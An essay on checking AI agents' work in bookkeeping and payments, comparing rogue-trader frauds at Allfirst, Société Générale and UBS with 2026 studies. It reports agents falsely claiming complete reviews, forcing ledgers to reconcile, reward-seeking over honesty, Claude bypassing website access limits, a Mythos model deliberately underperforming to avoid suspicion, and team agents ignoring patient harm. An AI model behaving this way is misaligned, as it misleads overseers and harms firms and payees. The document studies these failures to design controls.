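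A payments checker needs to know whether the agent looked at all the documents. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), using 12 models and five review tasks, one of which was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, so the choice of model matters, but no model was reliable. Grok-4.6 seldom falsely claimed a complete review and usually just did not mention the gap, which is harder for a reader to notice.

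Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. However, the tasks were designed to provoke incomplete work, with evidence scattered across large collections of files. Newer models have since come out, and a three-page invoice is much easier to review. The percentages therefore don't transfer to accounts payable, though a month-end close with hundreds of attachments may be closer to the test.

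Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. One model said its web-research agent was validated and every citation worked, one round after a grader had told it that no citations matched. If this pattern holds in finance, a checker can mostly trust "I could not find the delivery record" but should verify "all documents match".

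The test closest to bookkeeping is *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models bundles of invented invoices, bank statements and contracts. The models had to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and produce a balance sheet. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it got the accounts and amount right, and stronger instructions about citation barely changed this. A checker therefore can't rely on the reference number beside an entry and has to open the document to see whether it supports the entry.

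The models' summaries were also often worse than their entries. When Tumpati and colleagues ran DeepSeek Chat's entries through ordinary ledger software, the balance sheet was exactly right 47% of the time, while the model's own balance sheet was right only 7% of the time. All six models are now fairly old, and the best current models may do much better. Even so, a bank has no good reason to let the agent write any total the checker sees when the ledger can calculate it.

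In the same study, telling models that their totals didn't agree greatly improved the balance sheets, but it made smaller models worse at reporting contradictions between the source documents. In making the figures agree, a model may resolve a contradiction that a human needed to see.

None of these cases involves an agent setting out to defraud anyone. An agent came closer in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation by Sakana AI and KPMG's Japanese firm in which six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or profit. Like Rusnak's options, these would have put results on the books with little or no real business behind them. The trades needed the agreement of the other company's agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused them, whereas Rusnak's trades had no real counterparty who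 could refuse.

A log recorded by the surrounding software is a better source for the checker than the agent's note. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points better than simply asking the same model to look for false claims. The log must also be accurate. At Bashi AI, a faulty script had recorded failed tests as passed. Even an accurate log can't show whether an invoice is genuine, only that the agent opened it.

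### What explanations do to reviewers

Banks might hope that a clear explanation from the agent would make its mistakes easier to see. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 members of the public, who judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against three passages picked by a keyword search, and the third against an explanation written by an AI model.

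| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the study's average acceptance and accuracy. Irons and colleagues confirm the direction of the effect, reporting that people who saw explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. Those people were also the fastest, and just as confident as everyone else.

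Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because people with explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers. A bank that measured only how often its checkers were right could miss the problem, since almost all payments are correct.

Caution is warranted because the participants were not professionals and the people shown explanations could not open the article. Irons and colleagues had also told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes identified an answer as wrong. An agent's note on its own payment would usually be a justification too, but a bank could also ask for reasons against paying.

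*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite effect with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation recovered from the error 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. The results most likely differ because an LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can follow the reasoning and find the flaw. When an AI writes that a bank account matches the supplier file, the reader can't see the file. Explanations may therefore help a checker with an accounting judgment, such as whether a cost belongs in this year or next, when the contract is on the screen. They are likely to do harm when the checker relies on them instead of looking something up.

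Links to the evidence are a partial solution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises studies in which links reduced reliance on wrong answers, although few people opened them. For a payment, the approval screen could show the account number from the invoice beside the one in the supplier file, with the software fetching both directly. The checker would then see the evidence without clicking, and the agent would not choose what was shown.

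### Tying an approval to what the checker saw

Even when a checker reviews good evidence, the payment may differ from what they approved. An agent might correct the draft after approval, or reuse last month's approval for a slightly different invoice. In *Guarded Commits* (2026), Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues propose a design to prevent this. They object that a log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved, or under which rules.

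In their design, the system first fixes the version of the approval policy that applies. It then saves an exact copy of the evidence shown to the reviewer, who can approve, reject or edit the item. The decision goes into a ledger that allows additions but no changes, along with a hash of the item, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential that can carry out the action. Before acting, it checks four conditions:

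- the steps actually taken included the required approval;
- the decision was made under the policy version and the state of the ledger fixed at the start;
- the item about to take effect is identical to the one approved, including any edit;
- any reused or automatic approval meets the rules for reuse or automation.

If any check fails, the adapter does not act. For example, if a checker approves $10,000 to the pump supplier and the agent then changes one digit of the account number, the hash no longer matches and the payment stops. The agent also cannot reuse an old approval for new evidence, because reuse requires the same policy and equivalent evidence, and creates a fresh record. The option to edit would also have helped the engineer at Bashi AI who approved a change "with one precondition", because only the corrected version could then have been merged.

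As at Bashi AI, the control fails if the agent can use a person's login. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that common coding tools usually leave the user's credentials accessible to the agent.

The design was tested on records of past human decisions: 33,056 code reviews, 236,532 translations and 1,447 writing suggestions. Replaying the records reproduced the hash of every item they included. In a separate test on 999 artificial workflows, the design caught every missing or misplaced approval. In the replays, one rule let short, apparently low-risk translations through without review, and in roughly 63% of the cases it added, the outcome differed from what a person had decided. The ledger made it possible to trace the added disagreement to that rule.

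The test did not include a live approval system, and none of the records involved payments. The records also contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the credential check ran on invented data. The replays show that the records can be built and checked, but not that the design would stop bad actions in a working bank.

A guarded commit also records evidence whether it is good or bad. At Allfirst, it would have recorded that the back office saw two offsetting tickets and no confirmation, and the trades would have passed if the policy allowed that. It would have helped only if the policy had required a confirmation from the other bank, obtained without going through Rusnak. The trades then could not have taken effect until someone called that bank.

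### Asking the other party

Promontory Financial Group recommended that Allfirst confirm every trade immediately, even if no cash moves, and send its own confirmations without waiting for the other side's. Once a year, the bank should also confirm all open trades with every counterparty as of the same date. Risk control should get prices directly from the market, and counterparty details should come from a source independent of the traders.

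For supplier payments, the equivalent is to call the supplier before paying a new or changed bank account. The telephone number must come from records that the maker cannot alter, because a forged invoice may carry the forger's number. If an AI agent drafted the payment, it should not look up the number, make the call or summarise the reply. Otherwise the confirmation comes from the maker, as it did when Rusnak used counterfeit logos, and later when e-mails were forged at Société Générale.

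Calling about every payment would cancel out much of the saving from using an agent, so a firm has to choose which ones to check. Checking a random sample takes little work and shows how far to trust the agent's notes. If 37% of the notes contained an unsupported claim, as in the programming sessions, comparing five with the underlying documents would find at least one such claim about 90% of the time. But if one payment in a thousand goes to a thief's account, a sample of five will almost always miss the theft. Changes of bank account are few enough for a firm to confirm every one.

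## A maker who works around the checks: Société Générale, 2008

The back office at Allfirst exposed Rusnak by telephoning the banks he claimed to have traded with. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, got around this check by cancelling his false trades before the calls were due. His hidden bets cost the bank €4.9 billion.

Most of the detail comes from Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's General Inspection department. The inspectors could not question Kerviel's former manager or his trading assistant, and the bank had a financial interest in how the events were described. But the report sharply criticizes the bank's managers and lists dozens of warnings that staff failed to follow up.

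### From small bets to €49 billion

Kerviel worked on a desk that sold turbo warrants, a type of option popular with private investors. His job was to hedge those sales, so that the bank earned a margin whichever way the market moved. The whole desk had a market risk limit of €125 million.

He began making unauthorised bets on shares in 2005 and moved on to futures on European share indices, mainly the German DAX, in 2007. By July 2007 his position exceeded €30 billion, about 240 times the desk's limit. He ended the year with no open index positions and a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008, he bet €49 billion that the market would rise. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and closed it over the next three days, losing €6.4 billion. Subtracting the 2007 profit gives the net loss of €4.9 billion.

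The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel stole money. Some of the hidden gains went into the €43 million of earnings he declared for 2007, which could have raised his bonus.

### Three kinds of false entry

Kerviel's futures were real exchange trades, and they appeared in the bank's systems. Those systems would have shown enormous risks and large profits or losses, so he added false entries to cancel them out.

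Kerviel most often hid his positions by entering false trades in the opposite direction. If he had really bet €1 billion on a fall in the DAX, a false purchase of the same size made his overall position look close to zero. The inspectors counted 947 of these trades, which he later cancelled.

He also entered 115 pairs of false trades at prices far from the market price, to hide profits and losses on positions he had already closed. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. The pair left no position, but it put a loss of €22.7 million on the books to offset real gains. Rusnak had used pairs of options in a similar way, but to hide losses.

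The third technique used provisions, which are adjustments to the value that the trading system calculates. Trading assistants entered them to correct errors in pricing models, usually for no more than a few hundred thousand euros. The software also let traders enter them. The inspectors found at least nine that hid Kerviel's gains, some entered by his trading assistant. The largest, in January 2008, was for €1.49 billion and hid almost all of the 2007 profit.

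All three techniques depended on knowing when each check would happen. Banks normally confirm a trade with a deferred start date only a few days before it starts. Suppose Kerviel entered a false trade on 1 June that was due to start on 1 July. Nobody would ask the other side about it until about 26 June, so on 20 June he could cancel it and enter another one starting in August. Other features gained him time in similar ways:

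| Feature of the false entry | Check that came too late |
|---|---|
| Start date weeks away | Confirmation with the other side, about five days before the start |
| Trade with one of the bank's own subsidiaries | Monthly comparison of the two companies' accounts |
| A placeholder such as "pending" instead of a counterparty's name | Query about a mismatch between the trading and settlement systems |
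| Temporary provision | Review at month end |

Each of these checks would have caught a false entry that stayed on the books long enough. Kerviel also varied his techniques, which meant he had to explain himself to the same person less often.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors found 74 alerts in which control staff had e-mailed about an anomaly in Kerviel's trading. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other ten. One false trade was due to mature on a Saturday. In June 2007 a comparison with a subsidiary's accounts showed earnings differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion.

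Staff mostly followed their procedures, and the inspectors found only three exceptions. The procedures required staff to obtain an explanation and clear the difference, but did not explicitly require anyone to check that the explanation was true or to tell a manager when the amount was very large. Kerviel could usually satisfy staff by cancelling or changing the trade, which removed the difference. In one case the back office accepted an e-mail saying that the trade would be cancelled. The market risk team raised 25 of the alerts but attributed the anomalies to recurring problems with recording trades.

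Seven times, Kerviel supported his answers with forged e-mails. The inspectors later searched the bank's e-mail archive and found that he had never received the originals. The same search would have exposed the forgeries at the time.

Some controls did not exist. No one in the operations division reviewed cancelled or modified trades, trades with deferred start dates, trades with placeholder counterparties, positions with a high face value, or adjustments made between month ends. The inspectors concluded that such reviews would probably have revealed the fraud.

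Supervision was also weak. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007 and had no direct replacement for two and a half months. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main portfolio. The next manager had no trading experience and did not consult the daily record of trades. According to Société Générale, consulting it would have allowed him to detect the fraud.

As at Barings, cash movements provided evidence that did not depend on the trader's entries. The bank's futures broker required a deposit against each position and sent a daily statement broken down by account. From April 2007 Kerviel's main portfolio accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits his division owed the broker in Frankfurt, and for as much as 60% in early November. The team that covered the deposits looked only at the total and did not know that one account belonged entirely to his portfolio. A manager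 five levels above Kerviel received a monthly breakdown of the costs but was too senior to study it in detail.

In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded, also asked about his strategy and mentioned a purchase of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The bank's compliance department sent Kerviel's explanation for verification to his manager, who did not react.

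### The trades he cancelled too late

At the end of 2007, Kerviel was hiding his profit behind eight false trades with a subsidiary. The daily report on counterparty risk left out trades within the group. In early January he had the subsidiary's name changed to that of an outside firm, and on 7 January the report showed a huge exposure to that firm. Staff suspected an error. One of them asked Kerviel about it and later admitted not understanding his answer.

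Kerviel cancelled the eight trades on the evening of 9 January. The next day the alert was gone from the report, and the risk team considered the matter closed.

But another department was calculating how much capital the bank had to hold, using data it had received on 8 January, before the cancellation. Its results on 15 January showed the eight trades, and their effect was too large to ignore. A support team on the trading side replied that the trades had already been cancelled, and forwarded its earlier e-mails with Kerviel. The department kept asking because it needed to know how to treat the trades in the year-end figures.

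On 17 January Kerviel learned that the problem arose because the bank had no collateral agreement with the firm he had named. He then said the real counterparty was a different firm, which brought the figure down sharply, and the next day he produced a forged e-mail to support this. Several managers still found his explanation unclear, and one suggested calling the second firm. The call, on Saturday 19 January, revealed that the trades were fictitious.

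Kerviel's usual method failed for two reasons. The capital calculation used a saved copy of the data, so cancelling the trades did not remove them from the calculation. And someone finally checked with the supposed counterparty instead of asking Kerviel for another document.

### Did the bank know?

Kerviel admitted making the false trades but insisted from the start that his superiors knew what he was doing. They denied it. Orange's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair* describes a working paper that an accountant wrote for French prosecutors in May 2008. Given the number of alerts, the accountant called it "barely plausible" that Kerviel's direct superior was unaware. The accountant also cited the head of surveillance at the Eurex exchange, who argued that the bank must have known about the positions because it had paid the cash Eurex demanded on them.

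The bank had information about the payments, but this does not establish that a manager had connected them with Kerviel's positions. According to Société Générale, the back office paid one combined amount each day for many traders, and the total showed no clear connection with his positions until mid-January 2008.

The paper also questioned the bank's motives. French law let a company deduct an exceptional loss from its taxes only if the loss did not result from failings in its own controls. As Orange reports, Société Générale received a €2.2 billion tax rebate, so it benefited from presenting the fraud as too complex for its controls to catch. The bank replied that the tax question had not come up in the investigation and dismissed the paper as a "supposed document".

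French courts convicted Kerviel in 2010 and again on appeal, rejecting his claim that the bank had known. They treated the bank's negligence as a separate question. The banking regulator had already fined Société Générale €4 million for control failures. In June 2016 the advocate general, who represents the state, told the Versailles court of appeal that the bank's failings had made the fraud possible or easier, and that the bank deserved no damages. That September the court cut the damages Kerviel owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million.

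The disagreement over whether managers knew matters less for the design of controls than it did in court, because either way staff cleared alerts without finding out what the trades were. If managers knew, the checkers had nobody willing to back a refusal; otherwise, they were accepting explanations that nobody tested.

### AI models that make the books agree

Kerviel learned what each check compared and made entries that would pass it. An AI agent that keeps accounts can also pass checks with invented entries, since these can balance a ledger as well as correct ones.

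Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, reported this problem in 2025. Its test, AccountingBench, measured whether language models could close the books of a real company, meaning complete its accounts for a period. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the test used one year of the company's records. The company sold software by subscription, and Penrose compared the models' work with a human accountant's. Penrose described models forcing the ledger to reconcile when they could not explain a difference. Those models are now obsolete, and the test covered only one company.

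The FinBalance experiment by Tumpati and colleagues tested how feedback about totals affects a model under more controlled conditions. The feedback might report that the model had given current assets as $48,500 when its entries implied $51,300. The model then had one chance to revise. For the three models tested, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

Some of the document bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose total did not match its contents. The right answer was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After feedback about the totals, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the contradiction 52 percentage points less often, Qwen 3 235B 17 points less often, and Gemini 3 Flash 13 points less often, though the drop for Gemini could be chance. The exact sizes are uncertain because this part of the test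 used only 23 contradictory bundles. Tumpati and colleagues argue convincingly that the feedback pushed the models towards making the totals agree because it covered only the totals. An accounting package that rejects an entry with the message "does not balance" could have the same effect.

Newer models still have trouble with bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully correct on all eight attempts.

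A reconciliation can pass even when the books are wrong. In one task, a law firm wanted to compare its record of costs paid on behalf of clients with the matching account in its general ledger. Both balances were zero, so Muse-Spark-1.1 reported that they reconciled and recommended only relabelling $2,950 of costs. It missed $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers that the firm had recorded as an ordinary expense but should have recorded in the account being checked. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document explaining how to treat them.

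In another task, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted. The release required the donor's written authorisation, but the model treated a programme director's report as that authorisation. A checker who only confirmed that a supporting document was attached would have approved the entry.

These two cases look more like errors than attempts to get past a check. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models and attributed most of the failures to faulty reasoning. The scores also understate what models can do on ordinary work, because the designers chose tasks that earlier models had done badly on, and stronger models have appeared since. The models could not ask a colleague questions, as a junior accountant would. Even so, an honest mistake can leave the totals matching, just as a deliberate misstatement can.

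### Training that rewards the grader's approval

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader for a bookkeeping task checked only whether the ledger balanced, inventing an entry would score as well as finding the real mistake. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader scores highly and producing that.

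Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

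| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version almost always kept its promise when it had learned that the grader valued honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it expected to score well. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training in a wider set of coding tests about harmless style choices, though by amounts that varied between tests.

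The study did not test the finished version of o3, and its tests involved code, not accounts. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some other feature of the invented documents influenced the results. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to do what its grader rewards, but a bank cannot use it to determine whether the agent it has bought behaves this way.

Ordinary testing may also fail to show the bank whether a model is pursuing the intended goal or the grader's approval. Both kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer intended, and differ when the check is absent or flawed. An agent could do excellent work on test reconciliations with known answers, then force entries to make the accounts match in the first month when the documents conflict.

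### When a restriction stands in the way

An agent can go wrong because a check is flawed, or because it carries on after a restriction blocks its task, when it should stop and ask.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of this kind. In two of its four categories of action, Claude worked around a restriction, either by reaching data that a website had put behind an access control or a fee, or by getting around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, it submitted a sensitive form on a real site when it should not have, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude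 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

These examples come from testing and Anthropic's own use, so they do not show how often an agent in accounts payable would do the same. But accounts payable has many rules that can keep an agent from finishing a task. For example, a payment above a limit needs another approval, and a new supplier needs a verified bank account. An agent trying to get around these rules could split the payment or reuse an old supplier record, and the resulting draft might look normal.

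### Intent and evidence

Kerviel meant to deceive. He knew the trades were false, forged documents to support them, and changed his story when he learned what was troubling the people questioning him. A model that forces a ledger to balance may not intend to deceive anyone. It may be producing the result that scored highly in training, or the one specified in an error message.

The available evidence suggests that, in the incidents developers have reported, AI models often pursue a result without concealing what they do. In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed more serious incidents from its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had stayed on their assigned exercises, even when their actions were harmful, and had never tried to conceal evidence of what they did.

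The distinction is not absolute. Anthropic has also published case studies from tests in which agents altered records or hid a change to code. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Kerviel faced a similar problem at the end of 2007, when he had a profit of €1.5 billion and declared €43 million.

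A checker who sees only the finished draft often cannot tell whether the maker was lying, trying to pass a check or making a mistake, because in each case the totals agree and the difference that prompted a query has gone. The cause becomes important once someone finds a false entry. After a fraud, investigators have to assume that the maker's other explanations may also be lies. If an agent was only trying to pass a check, the firm may be able to see plainly from its log what it did, and can look for the same pattern in its other drafts.

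The reviews that were missing at Société Générale would help against all three causes, because they examine how an entry came to pass. They have close equivalents for an agent's drafts:

| Review missing at Société Générale | Equivalent for an AI agent's drafts |
|---|---|
| Cancelled or modified trades | Drafts the agent withdrew or changed after a query or error message |
| Trades with deferred start dates | Future-dated payments, and entries that reverse automatically the next month |
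| Placeholder counterparties | Items in a suspense account, which holds entries nobody has identified yet |
| Positions with a high face value | Large entries that offset each other |
| Adjustments between month ends | Manual adjustments entered and removed within the month |

The first row probably matters most. Société Générale thought that managing so many false entries must have taken Kerviel a lot of work, and he was so reluctant to take holidays that a senior manager raised it formally four times. But an agent can revise a draft dozens of times in minutes. A firm should save both the first and final versions in a place the agent cannot change, much as the capital department's copy preserved the eight trades. The checker could then see that an entry balanced only on the fourth attempt and ask what had changed.

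The agent also needs an acceptable way to leave a difference unresolved. Accounting software could accept "documents conflict" as a valid outcome and send the case to a person. A firm that measures its agent by the share of accounts it reconciles should count these cases as completed work, because otherwise it rewards the agent for hiding conflicts.

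## Checkers who serve the people they check: UBS, 2011

In July 2008, six months after Société Générale discovered Kerviel's bets, the Swiss bank UBS examined whether a trader could do the same there. The reviewers found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit for long, but found that support and control staff were not challenging traders enough. In September 2011, UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London office, had lost $2.3 billion on unauthorised bets. Investigators traced the first concealment to December 2008, five months after the review.

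Adoboli worked on a desk that traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares. A London court sentenced him to seven years in prison for fraud. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) describes checkers who found some of the false entries and then let Adoboli explain them away.

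### Clearing breaks on the trader's word

Like Kerviel, Adoboli hid real positions behind false trades that seemed to offset them. Some were recorded as futures trades with another part of the bank. Each side of such a trade should have its own entry, but the software accepted a counterparty named only "internal" and did not require a second entry. Two of the bank's reconciliations showed that the other side was missing. One trade stayed on the daily list of exceptions from mid-July 2011 until August, when Adoboli reversed it. A junior employee accepted his explanation, and nobody told Product Control, the finance team that verified traders' profits.

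The Operations Division ran these reconciliations. Its job was to make sure the trading records were complete and accurate, but in practice it worked as a support service. The FSA found "a culture of helping the traders to clear breaks" using whatever explanations the traders gave. Much of the division's reporting to managers was meant to improve efficiency and did not show patterns by desk or trader.

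Some staff also hoped to move into trading jobs, which may have made them more accommodating. The FSA is cautious about this because the investigation did not assess individuals. Adoboli's desk had a history of breaks, and junior staff seem to have expected many of them, so they stopped investigating them or reporting them to managers.

That expectation was partly reasonable. If most of a desk's breaks come from late bookings, the next one probably does too. But the breaks had become much larger. According to *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), by the Swiss regulator FINMA, the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion from June 2011, when the desk's overnight risk limit was $50 million.

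An AI agent that often produces harmless mismatches could create the same expectation. A firm can guard against this by requiring outside evidence for any break above a certain size or age, however familiar it looks. The agent's own account of the break would not count as evidence. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) urges regulators not to rely on such accounts either.

### How $1.6 billion of losses left the daily figures

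Product Control could suspend a profit or loss, which means leaving it out of the day's figures while someone corrects an apparent booking error. The procedure is sensible, because a clerk who adds a zero to a trade can make the books show a large loss that never happened. But at UBS the trader usually told Product Control that a suspension was needed, and until 18 August 2011 the daily report did not list suspensions separately.

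Adoboli requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion that August, about 30 times the revenue his desk had recorded in its best recent quarter. A junior product controller did not adequately challenge them or refer them to a superior. According to FINMA, Adoboli persuaded Product Control that $1 billion of losses were booking errors and promised to correct them soon.

Senior staff did little better. A month-end check found a break of 209 million Swiss francs in the July accounts. Senior managers learned of it on 19 August, and on 24 August a risk committee discussed it and concluded that no money was at risk. A week later Adoboli cleared the break himself. More senior checkers would have found it easier to refuse his explanations, but even the committee needed evidence from someone other than Adoboli.

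### Reports that reached the wrong people

In April 2011, UBS moved the desk into a new division. The desk's old supervisor had sat near the traders in London, and the new one worked in the United States. A computer system was supposed to send supervisors reports of cancelled, amended and late trades. The report on ETF trades kept going to the old supervisor, who acknowledged the warnings although he was no longer responsible for the desk. The report on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that it went only to the traders on the desk.

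UBS's internal auditors had already found in June 2010 that the bank did not always ensure that supervisors received the reports they needed. They rated the problem as medium risk, so they could close it by reviewing evidence of a fix, without testing the fix themselves.

That December, a follow-up to the 2008 review concluded that communication and training had dealt with the weak culture of challenge. Concealment had by then been going on at the ETF desk for two years, but the follow-up dropped a suggestion to examine the ETF business specifically, because internal audit had recently covered the desk.

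The bank's rewards also undermined its training. According to FINMA, UBS gave Adoboli pay rises and bonuses after he had clearly and repeatedly breached compliance rules. Once, he told his manager that he had made $6 million from a position far above his limit. The manager congratulated him, and only later reminded him that he needed permission to exceed the limit.

### When the target is throughput

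One of these causes weakens when the maker is an AI agent. A checker won't approve an agent's drafts in the hope of joining its team, or have to share an office with it after refusing one. But the managers who introduced the agent may have promised savings that depend on quick approvals. The checkers would then be under pressure to meet a target, which may be harder to challenge than a trader.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set such a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, each merged per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, output per active developer had roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of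 reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but approved about twice as many without comment. The extra work mostly led to more of these silent approvals, although the reviewers may still have read the changes.

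Reviewers checked AI-written changes at least as closely as others. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The problem was the total volume of changes, which reduced how much review each one received. In a payments team, agents' drafts could likewise take review time away from the payments that people still prepare.

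*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar loss of depth. Human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024, both on changes with traces of AI and on those without. Yet the share of non-AI changes that received a human review stayed at about 80%. A bank that tracks only whether someone approved each payment would miss such a decline.

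Adding an AI reviewer may not reduce the work of human reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after software projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each.

### What a revert rate can show

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden increase in obvious faults, but much weaker evidence about whether reviewers were still catching errors.

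The number of reverts depends on how many errors makers commit, what share of them reviewers miss, and what share of the missed errors the team later finds and reverts. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch half. Twenty faulty changes get through, the team later reverts ten of them, and the revert rate is 1%. Then AI tools halve the number of faulty changes to 20, but the overworked reviewers catch none. Twenty faulty changes get through again and the team reverts ten, so the revert rate stays at 1% even though reviewers have stopped catching errors.

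The rate could also stay low because fewer people look at the code after it merges. A team may leave a faulty change in place because nobody has noticed the fault or because patching it is easier than undoing the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they do not rule out lower quality.

Returned and recalled payments are an even weaker measure for a finance department, because a thief does not send the money back and a supplier may take weeks to complain. Losses can also grow while the error rate stays the same. A firm that triples its payments, with the same error rate and average loss per error, will lose three times as much.

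To measure its checkers, a firm needs to know how many errors they catch and how many they miss. It can record every error they stop and estimate the number they miss by rechecking a random sample of approved drafts against outside records. If checkers stopped 30 errors and the firm estimates that another 10 got through, they missed about a quarter.

### When nobody owns the result

Several UBS teams looked at parts of Adoboli's activity, but FINMA found that they did not combine their information. The supervisors' computer system let Operations flag suspicious items for review, but staff apparently never used this feature. Psychologists call this kind of problem diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others are present.

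AI agents can behave in a similar way. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted, so the agents had to choose between them. A single agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

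Programs written by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and two less capable models showed little difference. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours explained about 84% of the gap. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the job, even after seeing a problem they would have fixed when working alone.

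Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager raised it by 32 points. The drawback was that catching more sepsis meant treating more patients.

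The same combination worked best in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly there. The study tested only Claude models, and newer versions have since come out.

These results apply most directly to a firm that uses several agents to prepare one payment, such as one to read the invoice, one to match it to the order and one to draft the entry. One of them should be responsible for the whole draft, but its check would not be independent if it used the same model and documents as the others.

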